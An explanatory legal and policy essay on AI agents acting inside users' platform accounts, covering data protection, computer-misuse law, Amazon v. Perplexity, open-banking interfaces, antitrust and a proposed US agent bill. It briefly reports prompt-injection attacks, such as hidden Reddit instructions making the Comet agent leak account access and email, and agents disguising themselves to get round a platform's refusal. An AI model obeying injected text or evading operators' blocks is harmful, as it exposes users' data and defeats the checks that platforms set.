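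Oddly, the owner of an unprotected database can therefore have more contractual freedom than the owner of a protected one. This is almost the reverse of *X v. Bright Data*, where X's contract claim failed because it held no copyright in the posts. A European operator with clear terms may therefore have a stronger case against a scraper than X had. Neither court considered a customer whose agent publishes or edits instead of copying.

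### Other people's data

Data-protection law is the part of European scraping law that most directly affects ordinary account holders. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), even just reading personal data with software counts as processing it, whether or not the data are public. The regulation exempts purely personal or household activities, but not running a shop or a professional podcast.

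Using an agent to answer customers' messages adds to a seller's duties towards those customers under the GDPR. The seller needs a lawful reason for the processing, has to tell customers who receives their data, and should let the agent see no more than the task requires. If the agent's provider handles the data only on the seller's instructions, the two also need a written contract that meets the GDPR's requirements, which a consumer subscription may not include. If the provider uses the messages to train its models, it becomes responsible for that use, and the seller may find it hard to justify having shared them.

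A hosted agent usually makes these duties heavier, because the provider's servers hold the login session as well as the page text. If an injected instruction makes an agent send customers' addresses to a stranger, that could be a data breach, which the seller would normally have to report within 72 hours.

The French regulator's decision on KASPR shows that acting through a user's own browser doesn't avoid these rules. KASPR sold a browser extension that gave customers contact details for people whose LinkedIn profiles they visited. The regulator fined it €240,000 in December 2024, partly because it had collected contact details that members had chosen to show only to some people. KASPR built a database of about 160 million contacts, so its case is very different from that of a seller answering 20 messages. A recruiter whose agent saved the details of everyone it viewed would be closer to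 KASPR's situation.

### The UK Computer Misuse Act

Read literally, Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 is stricter than the CFAA. A person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function in order to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Prosecutors don't have to prove loss or damage. Access is unauthorised unless the person has the right to control that kind of access or has consent from someone who does.

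The operator of a publishing platform usually controls access to it, so an account holder's permission may not be enough for an agent provider. The operator has agreed to let the account holder open the console, but could argue that it consented only to access by hand. English courts haven't settled whether a ban in the terms of service limits consent in this way. The knowledge requirement would protect someone who never noticed the ban, but not someone who kept using an agent after a clear warning.

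In *Allison* (1999), the House of Lords held that permission to see some data doesn't extend to other data of the same type. The case involved an American Express employee who was allowed to open only the customer accounts assigned to her but looked at others. Her conduct differs from that of an agent that stays within its user's account.

The Act also makes it an offence to impair a computer deliberately or recklessly. A teenager who had sent about five million emails to his former employer argued that anyone with an email server consents to receiving email. The High Court decided in *DPP v. Lennon* (2006) that such consent doesn't cover messages sent to disrupt the system. This is consistent with *Hamidi*, where six emails did the system no harm. A creator's agent that publishes once a week is safe under both decisions.

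The Act creates crimes but no right to sue, so an operator that wants compensation has to sue for breach of contract or bring another claim. Someone who uses an agent in their own open account could in theory be prosecuted, but this seems unlikely.

### The claims compared

| Claim | What must be shown | Scraping | Agent acting in its user's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| US hacking law (CFAA) | Unauthorised access; also $5,000 of loss in a civil suit | Weak for public pages, stronger behind a login | Depends on who enters and whether the operator has revoked permission |
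| Contract | Agreement to a term, and a breach; loss for compensation | May fail if the visitor was logged out or, in the US, if copyright law displaces the claim | Usually the operator's strongest claim against the account holder |
| Trespass to chattels | Harm, or threatened harm, to the server | Possible for heavy crawling | Very weak against one creator; more plausible against a large provider |
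| US anti-circumvention law | Getting past a barrier to a copyrighted work, or supplying a tool to do so | Courts disagree about bot barriers | Weak for the user's own work; riskier for a provider whose tool defeats bot checks |
| EU database right | Extraction that threatens the owner's investment | Strong against copying a large part of a database | Unlikely to cover one user's own records |
| GDPR | Processing personal data without meeting the regulation's duties | Applies even to public profiles | Applies when a business's agent reads customers' or listeners' data |
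| UK Computer Misuse Act | Access that the person knows is unauthorised | Unclear for public pages, stronger behind a login | Unsettled if the terms ban agents; riskier after a clear warning |

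## Should users be free to act through an agent of their choice?

The law described so far, mostly statutes written before agents existed, determines what operators can do about agents. Whether operators should be able to turn away an agent that a customer has chosen is a separate question. When Amazon threatened to sue over Comet, Perplexity accused it of denying people the "right to hire labor", meaning an assistant or employee who acts for them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Amazon's view was that a third party was using its store without its agreement.

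### The argument for delegation

Pattison and colleagues defend a general version of the idea behind Perplexity's complaint. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. A user is entitled to do something on a platform, such as publish an episode.
2. Someone who is entitled to do something may ordinarily do it through a delegate.
3. A delegate who stays within the user's instructions exercises the user's entitlement and claims no new one.
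4. Blocking that delegate therefore blocks the user.
5. So an operator that blocks the delegate needs a good reason.

The conclusion is only a presumption, which an operator with a good enough reason can overcome.

YouTube or eBay could dispute the argument's first premise by replying that the user's entitlement comes from their own terms, and that they only ever allowed people to use the site by hand. Pattison and colleagues answer that a site shouldn't make access depend on which browser someone uses, and that an agent is likewise a tool the user has picked. The comparison works well if a podcaster dictates the title and date and the agent fills them in, but less well if the agent decides what to publish, since no ordinary browser does that.

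The argument for step 2 uses an analogy with medicine, where a relative may make decisions for a patient who can't, and ignoring the relative would mean ignoring the patient. But the relative decides only because the patient can't, whereas most people who use agents could do the task themselves and want to save time. Many permissions also can't be passed on. For example, a gym member can't send a friend instead, and a student can't send a substitute to an exam.

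Pattison and colleagues have a good answer to the gym example. The friend gets something they would otherwise have had to pay for, but an AI agent would never have bought a membership. The exam is different, because an exam exists to test a particular person. Uploading an audio file is nothing like an exam, because who uploads it makes no difference to listeners. A personal message to a paying subscriber is closer to an exam, because it matters more who wrote it.

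Step 3 depends on whether the agent works only for its user, and the company that supplies the agent has its own interests. Perplexity's chief executive said in April 2025 that its browser would track what people do online to build "hyper personalized" advertising profiles, according to a publishers' brief described by PPC Land (2026). On Pattison and colleagues' account, an agent that collects training data for its provider while doing a task for a user has exceeded its authority.

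Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, proposes a legal test based on whose purpose the agent was serving. An agent's provider would inherit the customer's permission if it used the session only to complete a purchase, but would lose that protection if it used the session for a project of its own. Wu finds no evidence in the court record that Comet's Assistant was used this way.

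The test is attractive because it doesn't depend on where the browser runs, but providers could exploit it by writing their own projects into the terms that users accept. It is also hard for an operator to apply because, as Wu acknowledges, the platform never sees the user's instruction. Wu suggests examining the agent's requests and getting the rest of the evidence through a lawsuit, but that doesn't help an operator decide today whether to admit an agent. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that a browser's maker could send its agent commands that no user had asked for, and the resulting requests would still come from the user's computer.

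### Three principles

Pattison and colleagues propose three principles for a fairer system. *Delegation* is the presumption in favour of the user's agent. *Transparency* would require agents to identify themselves and the people they act for, and platforms to disclose which agents they block and why. *Proportional restriction* would allow a platform to restrict agents only to deal with a concrete risk, and only as far as necessary.

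Under the third principle, an operator worried that agents will change sellers' bank details would need evidence of that risk, such as past incidents or a test in which attackers tricked an agent into making the change. It would also have to show that its restriction would reduce the risk, that nothing milder would work as well, and that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks. A ban on all agents would probably not meet these requirements, because the operator could instead ask the account owner to confirm each change of bank details.

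Pattison and colleagues accept server costs, fraud, dangerous purchases and other people's privacy as possible reasons for a restriction. They reject locking in customers and protecting the platform from competitors as reasons.

These rules would be easier for Amazon to follow than for a small forum, which doesn't have the resources to test every new agent before deciding whether to let it in. They also require someone to judge the evidence. Operators know the most about fraud on their own sites and have good reasons not to publish everything they know, so a regulator or court might have to see some of the evidence in confidence.

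### The operator's case

The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,200 American publishers, told the Ninth Circuit that the right to authorise access belongs to a site's owner. In its view, users can't "pass along" their access once the owner has objected, and they may send an agent only if the owner and the agent's provider have reached an agreement. Its members worry mainly about paywalls and registration pages, which help pay for their reporting.

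Owning the servers gives an operator a strong claim to decide what it builds and sells, but a weaker one to decide what software its customers use. Pattison and colleagues note that the law has long protected screen readers and ad blockers, which also change how people use a site without asking its owner. The protection for ad blockers is less secure, since the German publisher Axel Springer has sued the maker of one over copyright. Pattison and colleagues also argue that platforms can't present themselves as neutral venues when users misbehave and then dictate how users reach them. This criticism is reasonable for a social network but doesn't fit a shop selling its own goods.

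Operators also have to deal with the consequences of agents' mistakes. In 2024, an earlier Perplexity feature called Buy with Pro placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Kaba, writing for Amazon, warned that this could make returns difficult, which is plausible because the person with the faulty goods wasn't the account holder. Comet avoids this problem by ordering through the customer's own account. Amazon's conditions also make customers responsible for everything done under their accounts, which weakens any argument based on Amazon's own responsibility for an agent's errors, though Amazon still has to pay people to answer the complaints.

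Amazon also objects that agents spoil a service it has spent billions designing. According to Kaba, for example, Comet doesn't offer customers the option of adding a product to an existing delivery. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said third-party agents often get prices wrong and lack a customer's shopping history, but he expected to find ways to work with them (quoted in CX Dive).

Customers are usually the best judges of whether an agent serves them well. Educated Guesswork observes that nobody downloads Comet and uses it on Amazon by accident, and someone whose agent keeps finding bad prices can stop using it. The objection that an agent may miss the option to combine orders is stronger than it first appears, because combining them also saves Amazon a shipment. An operator has more reason to intervene when an agent's mistakes harm someone other than its user.

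Amazon compared Comet to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, and later compared Muse to delivery apps too. Restaurants had good reason to want a say in whether delivery apps listed them, because some apps did so without their agreement and the restaurants got the blame for old menus and cold food. California passed a law in 2020 banning such listings. But an agent working in its user's own account is more like an assistant a regular customer sends to collect dinner. A restaurant could refuse to serve the assistant, but most people would expect it to explain why.

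### Costs for operators and other people

**Server load.** Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one request can generate 20 times as much traffic as a person. If 5% of a shop's customers used such agents and the rest browsed as before, its traffic would almost double. The 20-fold figure is anecdotal, and it probably describes research across many pages better than work in a console, where an agent opens much the same upload form as its owner would. Training crawlers also account for far more AI traffic than agents do. By one estimate that Pattison and colleagues cite, crawlers at their 2025 peak produced up to 32 times as much traffic as agents and other tools acting on a user's request. A platform can charge for heavy use or slow it down without banning light use.

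**Lost advertising.** Digital Content Next, a trade group whose members include The New York Times and BBC Studios, also filed a brief supporting Amazon. It argued that advertisers pay to reach humans, and that publishers can't measure their audience if agents pass as subscribers. *US publishers back Amazon in AI agent access dispute with Perplexity* (Tobitt, 2026) describes the brief's example of Salon, an online magazine that lost a mid-sized advertising buyer worried about non-human visitors. According to PPC Land, the brief also cited a study that put the annual cost of invalid traffic at $63 billion. That figure covers all kinds of bots and doesn't show how much agents contribute.

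Pattison and colleagues reply that people are already free to block advertisements, and that agents could make small payments for articles that their users wouldn't bother to make themselves. Few publishers could live on that income yet. Pattison and colleagues recognise this and would allow restrictions based on cost if advertising collapsed before anything replaced it. The complaint about measurement is easier to answer, because a publisher could leave agents out of its audience figures if the agents identified themselves. Neither complaint matters much in a console, which rarely carries advertisements.

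**Security.** Researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, showed that hidden instructions on a Reddit page could make Comet hand over its user's Perplexity account and take email from Gmail. Educated Guesswork accepts that such attacks are serious but notes that ordinary browsers also have flaws that let attackers take control, and Amazon doesn't appear to sue their makers for fixing them slowly. It also points out that a flaw that takes over a browser is too valuable to use for stealing an iPad, whereas prompt injection might become cheap enough for petty theft.

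An operator therefore has a good reason to require confirmation for payments, or to block an agent with a serious flaw until its provider fixes it, but a much weaker reason to exclude every agent permanently.

The argument for delegation helps least with other people's privacy, because users can pass on only their own permissions. A podcaster may read a listener's message, but the listener didn't agree to have it sent to an AI company. Digital Content Next complained that Comet sends copies of pages to Perplexity's servers, where a publisher can no longer correct or withdraw them. A listener who deletes an embarrassing comment would have the same problem if an agent had already captured it.

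A human assistant would read the comment too, but wouldn't normally send a copy to another company. The operator could hide listeners' names and messages from agents while still letting them upload episodes. To do this, it would have to know which sessions involve an agent.

**Places meant for people.** In March 2026, TomWikiAssist, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude, began editing Wikipedia and writing new articles. Volunteers noticed it and banned it after it identified itself as an AI. Pattison and colleagues support the ban because hundreds of similar agents could produce more edits than volunteers could check. They would also let support groups exclude agents, but they call such cases exceptional and would require a concrete justification.

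That requirement seems too strict for a support group. People join a bereavement forum for the company of others who have lost someone. An agent that posted one polite message a week would do no measurable damage, but the members would have good reason to object. This reasoning doesn't apply to an upload form, which nobody visits for company, though it may apply to comments and messages sent from the same account.

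### Does permission to do something once cover doing it 5,000 times?

Pattison and colleagues note that developers can restrict an agent to tasks its user "would be able and entitled to perform". For a person working by hand, the difference between being able and being entitled rarely matters. A music service may have no limit on uploads because it never needed one. Uploading 5,000 songs by hand, at four minutes each, would take 333 hours, or more than eight weeks of full-time work.

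Agents can save users time but can't increase how much they produce if delegation covers only what users could have done by hand. Extending delegation to everything the written rules allow gives users a power that the operator probably never meant to give them.

Suppose a platform has 10,000 creators who each upload one item a week, and it employs enough reviewers to check them all. If 100 of those creators use agents to upload 500 items a week each, weekly uploads rise from 10,000 to 59,900. Each item may be harmless, and no creator has broken a rule. But the reviewers can't keep up, and the other 9,900 creators wait longer for approval.

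The platform can prevent this without banning agents. If it limited everyone to five uploads a week and only those 100 creators used their full allowance, the total would be at most 10,400. So the better view is that users who delegate to an agent pass on their permission without enlarging it, and that an operator who relied on people being slow may set a written limit instead. That limit should also apply to work done by hand, because the burden on reviewers is the same.

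Applied to three creators, this view gives quite different results.

**A disabled author uploads one book.** The author can't use the upload form without help and asks an agent to fill it in. The comparison with a patient's relative fits this author better than anyone else, because the agent does something the author can't. It also adds no volume, since an author who could use a mouse would have uploaded the same book. The platform can ask the author to confirm that they own the rights, provided they can do so with the tools they use. It would need a very strong reason to block the agent, since that could stop the author from publishing at all.

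Suppose a shop owner sells the same products on two sites and wants an agent to keep prices and stock levels the same across 200 listings. The owner has already made each decision, and accurate stock figures keep customers from ordering items that have sold out. Volume could still become a problem. An agent that opened all 200 listings every 15 minutes would load 19,200 pages a day, while one that made a change only after a sale might make 30 updates. The operator can reasonably insist on something closer to the lower figure, but banning the agent would be harder to justify.

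If an account posts 5,000 generated songs of three minutes each, listening to them all would take 250 hours. The songs also take up space in search results, and where a service pays musicians from a shared fund, any money the songs earn reduces everyone else's share. Deezer, a French music service, said in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated songs a day, roughly a third of its uploads. A service facing that volume has good reason to limit uploads, and the account holder isn't exempt from the limit because an agent did the work.

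However, twenty employees uploading the same songs by hand would cause the same trouble, so the agent isn't the main problem. A folk archive might have 5,000 recordings, and with a limit of ten a week it would need almost ten years to publish them. The service could raise the archive's limit after checking who owns the recordings and listening to a sample. It could refuse to raise the limit for the generated songs if a sample of them contained hundreds of near-copies.

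Reading raises the same difficulty as publishing. A subscriber may read any article on a news site, but Digital Content Next fears that an agent using one subscriber's login could copy them all and repackage them for the agent's provider. That would go well beyond reading on the subscriber's behalf. The publisher could prevent much of it by limiting how many articles one account can open in a day.

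Scale can also be valuable when many people each contribute a little. According to the Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026), journalists and researchers study platforms with tools that rely on volunteers giving them access to their accounts. If 1,000 volunteers each shared 50 advertisements they had seen, researchers would have 50,000 examples without unusual activity on any account. This research could continue under a limit on each account, but a ban on automated tools would end it.

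### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Amazon argues that it can't protect customers from agents it doesn't know about. In a letter to Perplexity, Kaba wrote that transparency lets a service monitor agents and restrict the ones that harm customers. Kaba also demanded that Perplexity identify Comet's agent and respect whatever Amazon decided about it.

Perplexity argued that an agent has the same permissions as its user, which implies that it doesn't have to identify itself. *Amazon sends legal threats to Perplexity over agentic browsing* (2025) describes a risk for agents that do identify themselves, which is that Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and could block any rival it recognised. Amazon later blocked Muse, which made this fear look reasonable.

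Sending Chrome's user-agent string isn't strong evidence of bad faith by itself. Educated Guesswork explains that many sites give unfamiliar browsers a worse version of the page, so Vivaldi mostly uses Chrome's string and Brave often does something similar. Even Chrome's string mentions Mozilla and Safari, for the same historical reason. But copying a common string so that pages display properly is different from changing the string to get around a specific refusal, as Amazon says Perplexity did.

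Each company also accuses the other of being less open. Amazon's Buy for Me feature uses an agent to buy things from other retailers' websites. Digital Content Next says this agent identifies itself, follows sites' instructions to crawlers and doesn't use customers' logins, which proves that disclosure is technically possible. According to Tobitt, Perplexity told the court that its own agents were "much more transparent and limited". Buy for Me is the easier case, because an agent that never enters a customer's account on another site has less to disclose. Wu points out that every large platform will soon both receive agents and send them out. Such a company benefits from strict rules for visiting agents and relaxed ones for its own.

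Users would benefit from disclosure too. An operator that knew which agent was using an account could warn the account's owner about a newly discovered flaw in the agent, or hide third parties' messages from it. The operator would also have less need to detect agents by their pointer movements, a method that can mistake disabled customers for agents.

But neither side has much reason to go first. A provider that identifies its agent while operators remain free to block it may lose access. An operator that promises to admit identified agents gains little if other agents stay hidden. Pattison and colleagues' principles therefore make the two sides' duties depend on each other. Agents would have to identify themselves, and operators could then block them only for a concrete risk and would have to disclose the reason. A law would probably have to impose both duties at once.

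On pages that people may visit anonymously, Pattison and colleagues would let an agent show that somebody had authorised it without naming that person. This wouldn't help much in a console, where the operator already knows whose account it is. The sensitive information there is the name of the agent's provider, which an operator needs to block an agent with a dangerous flaw but could also use to shut out a competitor. A cryptographic signature can prove that the name is genuine but can't prevent the operator from using it against competitors.

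## When does the law make a platform open an interface?

Pattison and colleagues want agents to identify themselves and operators to admit them in return. European banks and payment apps have had a similar pair of duties since 2019, so banking is the best example of what happens when the law makes companies open an interface. Elsewhere such laws are rarer and narrower. Suppose a small press sells 40 ebooks through a platform with no upload API and wants its own software to submit new editions.

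### From shared passwords to bank interfaces

Before banks had APIs for this purpose, a budgeting app asked for the customer's online-banking username and password. Its servers logged in as the customer and copied balances and transactions from the pages. Payment services such as Germany's Sofort also filled in the transfer form, using a one-time code that the customer supplied. Technically, this was much like a hosted agent and had the same weaknesses. The bank couldn't easily tell the app from the customer, the app could see the whole account even if it needed only one balance, and the customer had to change the password to be sure of shutting the app out.

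German banks' standard terms barred customers from entering their PINs and codes on outside payment sites. In 2016 Germany's competition authority found those terms unlawful because they kept out rival payment services and weren't necessary for security. The banks had drawn up the terms jointly, which made the terms easier to challenge than rules set by a single platform.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), which applied from January 2018, turned the practice into a right. Customers who can reach a payment account online may have a licensed provider read it or start payments from it. The bank can't require a contract with the provider. It may refuse a provider only for objective, documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, and it must report the refusal to its regulator. The bank normally refunds the customer for an unauthorised payment straight away,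 then recovers the money from the provider if the provider was responsible.

Technical standards that took effect in September 2019 ended the anonymous logins by requiring each provider to identify itself with a digital certificate. A bank could either build a dedicated interface for providers or admit them through the pages its customers used. A dedicated interface had to be as available and as fast as those pages. If it left five requests in a row unanswered for 30 seconds each, providers could fall back on the customer pages until it recovered. Regulators could exempt a bank from offering this fallback once its interface had proved reliable.

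The standards therefore kept the automation of human pages as a backup. This gave banks a reason to make their interfaces work, because a bank that built a poor interface would have to keep supporting the automation it wanted to end.

### Obstacles, outages and the replacement rules

Many banks complied in ways that made the interfaces unpleasant to use. Some made customers prove their identity twice for one payment, or type in a long account number that the bank already knew. In June 2020 the European Banking Authority, which coordinates national bank regulators, published an opinion explaining which of these practices counted as illegal obstacles. Eight months later it had to tell the national regulators to make banks remove these obstacles.

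The standards themselves required customers to authenticate with their bank again every 90 days to keep an app connected, so someone with accounts at four banks had to do it about 16 times a year. Many customers let the connection lapse. The EU extended the interval to 180 days in 2023.

Apps also had to work with many different interface designs, because the law required an interface but did not specify its design. The UK avoided much of this problem by ordering its nine largest banks in 2017 to pay for a common standard. About 15 million people and businesses were using the resulting services by mid-2025.

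The European Commission proposed replacement rules in 2023, and the European Parliament and the member states reached a deal on them in November 2025, with a transition period before banks must comply. The Commission's proposal requires nearly every bank to offer a dedicated interface but no longer requires a permanent fallback. If the interface fails and the bank offers no effective alternative, a provider can ask the regulator for permission to use the customer pages. The proposal also lists prohibited obstacles and gives customers a dashboard where they can see which providers have access and withdraw it.

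The small press can use these rules to have accounting software watch for royalty payments and pay its printer, but not to submit an ebook. Still, the rules show that a law can open an interface to actions as well as data. Lawmakers had an easier job with payments, because a payment is a standard action and banks already had rules on who bears the loss when one goes wrong. Publishing platforms have no such standard actions or rules on losses.

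### The unfinished American rule

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, entitles consumers to their financial data in electronic form. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not issue a full rule under it until October 2024. The rule would require banks to give customers and the apps they authorised free access to transactions, balances and similar data through a dedicated interface. That interface would have to answer at least 99.5% of requests properly each month. Banks could not comply by letting apps copy the customer pages instead.

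Banking groups sued immediately. The bureau first sided with them, then decided to rewrite the rule, and in August 2025 it asked whether banks should be able to charge. The largest banks were originally due to comply from April 2026, but in October 2025 a federal judge in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until the bureau finished reconsidering it.

In July 2025, without waiting for the outcome, JPMorgan Chase told data aggregators, the companies that connect apps to banks, that it would start charging them. According to press reports, it complained internally that aggregators had sent it 1.89 billion requests in June, and that only 13% came from customers who were doing something at the time. The aggregators replied that customers were entitled to their own data and that fees could ruin small apps. By November, JPMorgan had signed paid agreements covering more than 95% of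 the requests it received.

JPMorgan had a fair complaint about apps that refresh data far more often than anyone looks at it. But a fee on every request also applies to the useful ones, and a bank that offers rival products can set the fee high enough to drive an app out of the market. A right of access therefore does little for apps unless someone limits what banks can charge. Even at its strongest, the 2024 rule mainly covered data, including the account details an app needs to arrange a payment. It created no general right to have software operate a bank account.

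### Why US competition law rarely compels access

In the United States, the press would almost certainly fail if it argued that a dominant platform was abusing its position by keeping its upload route closed. The Supreme Court said in 1919 that a private company may generally choose whom it deals with, and it has allowed few exceptions since.

The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). For years, a company that owned three of Aspen's four ski mountains sold a joint ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. The company then ended the arrangement and refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11%. The Court upheld a verdict for Highlands because the larger company had given up profitable sales and offered no convincing business reason for doing so, which suggested that it was willing to lose money to weaken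 a rival.

In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a New York law firm complained that Verizon had given competing phone companies poor access to its local network, which telecoms law required it to share. The Court held that antitrust law imposed no further duty. It reasoned that forced sharing can discourage companies from building things worth sharing, and that judges are badly placed to set prices and terms of access. It placed *Aspen Skiing* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability.

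Later courts applied this reasoning to software. Microsoft showed outside developers a set of Windows 95 interfaces and then withdrew them, which hurt Novell's WordPerfect. A federal appeals court ruled for Microsoft in 2013 because Novell hadn't shown that Microsoft gave up profits in a way that made sense only because it would harm competition. In 2021 a federal judge in Washington held that Facebook's general policy of refusing competing apps access to its API was lawful, even if Facebook had a monopoly.

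The press has a weaker case than Novell did. The platform has never offered an upload API, so it hasn't ended any profitable arrangement, and the press supplies the platform rather than competing with it.

A few legal theories remain for other cases. A dominant platform may break the law if it grants access only to customers who avoid its rivals, as an Ohio newspaper did in the 1940s when it refused advertisements from businesses that also advertised on local radio. An upload API reserved for publishers who sell nowhere else would raise the same problem. Some lower courts have also recognised a duty to share an "essential facility" that rivals can't reasonably duplicate, but the Supreme Court has never endorsed it, and a platform that accepts uploads by hand hasn't really denied access. A court can also order access as a remedy for a different violation. In September 2025 a judge ordered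 Google to share some search data with competitors after finding that it had unlawfully maintained its search monopoly.

### Europe and the WhatsApp cases

EU law is more willing to compel access, although it also starts cautiously. In *Bronner* (1998), an Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger rival's home-delivery network. The Court of Justice held that a dominant company must share such a facility only if access is indispensable, refusal would likely eliminate competition from the applicant, and the refusal has no objective justification. The newspaper had no right to the network because it could have used the post or built its own delivery scheme.

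The Court relaxed this test for digital platforms in the *Android Auto* case of February 2025. Google had refused to make an app for finding electric-car chargers work with Android Auto, its system for car screens. The Court held that access doesn't have to be indispensable where a dominant company built the platform for other firms to use as well. The company may have to create the missing interface within a reasonable time, and it can charge an appropriate fee. It can refuse if access would endanger security or is technically impossible.

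Meta's dispute over WhatsApp became an important test of how far this approach extends to AI. Businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an official API, for example to send order notifications, and AI companies used it too. Ribera (2026) recalls in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that people could message ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia, as well as Meta's own assistant.

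On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its terms to bar "providers and developers of artificial intelligence" from WhatsApp's business service, in a clause quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. The ban applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to companies already on WhatsApp, according to the Italian Competition Authority's decision to widen its case.

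Italy acted first because its competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built its own assistant into WhatsApp. On 22 December 2025, the authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms as far as they affected Italy, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Competition Authority ordered Meta to suspend application of WhatsApp business solution terms*. The order was an interim measure, issued before the authority had decided whether Meta had broken the law. The Italian Competition Authority's *A576* (2025) describes the case as one of possible abuse of a dominant position.

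The European Commission opened its own investigation that month. In March 2026 Meta readmitted the assistants for a fee. The Commission considered the fee no better than the ban, and according to PPC Land (2026) it extended its case to Italy in April. Meta offered a free month in May, as Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reported.

On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms, including free access, within five working days. The Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) gives three grounds for the order. First, WhatsApp appears to dominate consumer messaging in Europe. Second, Meta appears to have abused that dominance by closing an infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties". Third, waiting for a final decision could let Meta do lasting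 damage to a young market.

Meta said it would appeal, arguing that the order lets OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free at the expense of the European businesses that pay for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This is a serious objection to free access, since an assistant that chats with millions of people uses far more of the service than a shop sending delivery notices, but it's a weaker objection to access itself, because Meta could have proposed a cost-based fee. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said Meta's fee was too high for competitors to survive, but gave no details when she announced the order.

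The Commission has since published the full decision. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressure justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first. Neither authority has yet made a final finding that Meta broke the law.

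These cases help assistants that people message through an interface Meta had already built for businesses. They don't entitle anyone to have an agent read and answer messages in their own WhatsApp account.

The small press would have to show that the platform it uses is dominant, and that refusing an upload API harms competition as well as the press's own convenience. *Android Auto* might help a company that makes publishing software, especially if the platform already admitted a similar tool from someone else. If Spotify refused to connect a podcast host to its Distribution API, the host would have a more promising complaint than a podcaster who disliked the upload form, but it would still have to prove that Spotify was dominant.

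### The Digital Markets Act and the limits of data access

Under the EU's Digital Markets Act, a complainant doesn't have to prove dominance or harm to competition. The Act sets duties in advance for "gatekeepers", very large companies that the European Commission designates, including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet. The duties apply only to the services that the Commission lists for each company, such as Amazon's marketplace or YouTube.

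Two of the duties concern a user's own data. Gatekeepers must give individuals free tools to move the data they provide or generate on a listed service, including continuous and real-time access. Business users get similar access to the data that they and their customers generate, so an Amazon seller can authorise software to collect its sales figures without paying Amazon for the data. The seller needs customers' consent to collect personal data about them.

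If the press's platform were on the Commission's list, the press's reporting software could use an official route instead of reading the console's pages. That would remove one of the main reasons for automating a console. The press still couldn't have software upload a book, because the duty covers only handing over information. The Act's data rules don't settle who may upload an edition or change a price, how the platform should check the request, or who pays for a mistake.

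Other duties come closer to covering actions, but they don't require a website to let an agent operate it. Gatekeepers must let other companies use the same features of their operating systems and voice assistants that their own products use. This may help an agent that runs on a phone, but it doesn't give the agent access to a website's console. Large messaging services must also connect with rival services that ask, which lets people exchange messages across apps but doesn't give them a new way to run an account. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, notes that even these duties have been hard to enforce against Apple and Meta.

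### A right to delegate: the AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would go further than any of these laws, because it covers actions on large platforms of many kinds. His 2019 ACCESS Act, a similar bill that Congress never passed, would have required social networks with more than 100 million monthly American users to let people move their data and appoint another service to manage their privacy and account settings.

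The new bill began as a discussion draft on 29 June 2026. Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July, and the Senate sent it to its Commerce Committee (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). The details below come from the June draft, but the July bill has the same main provisions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

The draft covers any platform (a product, application or service) with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States in any month of the past year. These include social media, shopping, personal finance and AI services.

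A user has the right to appoint a "custodial user agent", defined as software the user has expressly authorised to deal with the platform within set limits and can dismiss at any time. The agent may manage purchases, account settings and "user-generated content", which should include publishing an episode or a video. The platform must maintain an interface that lets the agent do this "on the same terms as a user".

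**Equal treatment.** A platform that connects its own agent to its service must offer competing agents a functionally equivalent interface. If Amazon's assistant could reorder an item in one step, Amazon couldn't make a rival's agent take ten. A platform also couldn't redesign the interface in a way that unreasonably undermined other agents, even if that wasn't its purpose.

**Registration.** Under the draft, an agent's provider must register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before the agent uses the interface. The FTC or an approved certifier then has 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft leaves unclear whether the agent can use the interface during that time. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*, from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, justifies registration as protection against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, citing the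 quiz app that harvested Facebook users' data for Cambridge Analytica.

**Duties of agents.** Under the draft, an agent must follow its user's directions and reasonable expectations, act with ordinary care, keep records of what it does and avoid benefiting itself to the user's detriment. It may not use or share data for advertising or profiling, so the advertising profiles that Perplexity's chief executive described in 2025 would be illegal for a registered agent. Users can't waive these protections. The draft's broad definition of protected data includes a listener's comment that the agent reads for a podcaster, which gives some protection to people who never chose the agent.

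A platform could turn an agent away in four situations:

- its provider hasn't registered
- it repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity
- the customer has withdrawn consent
- it doesn't meet the platform's privacy and security standards

The last of these would cause the most argument. A platform must file its standards with the FTC, which publishes them, and the standards may be no stricter than reasonably necessary to deal with a threat. When the platform refuses an agent, it must give the provider its reasons, report them to the FTC and allow time to fix the problem. The draft gives 14 days, but the figure is in brackets, which usually means it was still open to negotiation. The platform can keep the agent blocked during that time. The provider can appeal to the FTC, but the draft sets no deadline for a decision, so a start-up could lose its customers before it wins its appeal.

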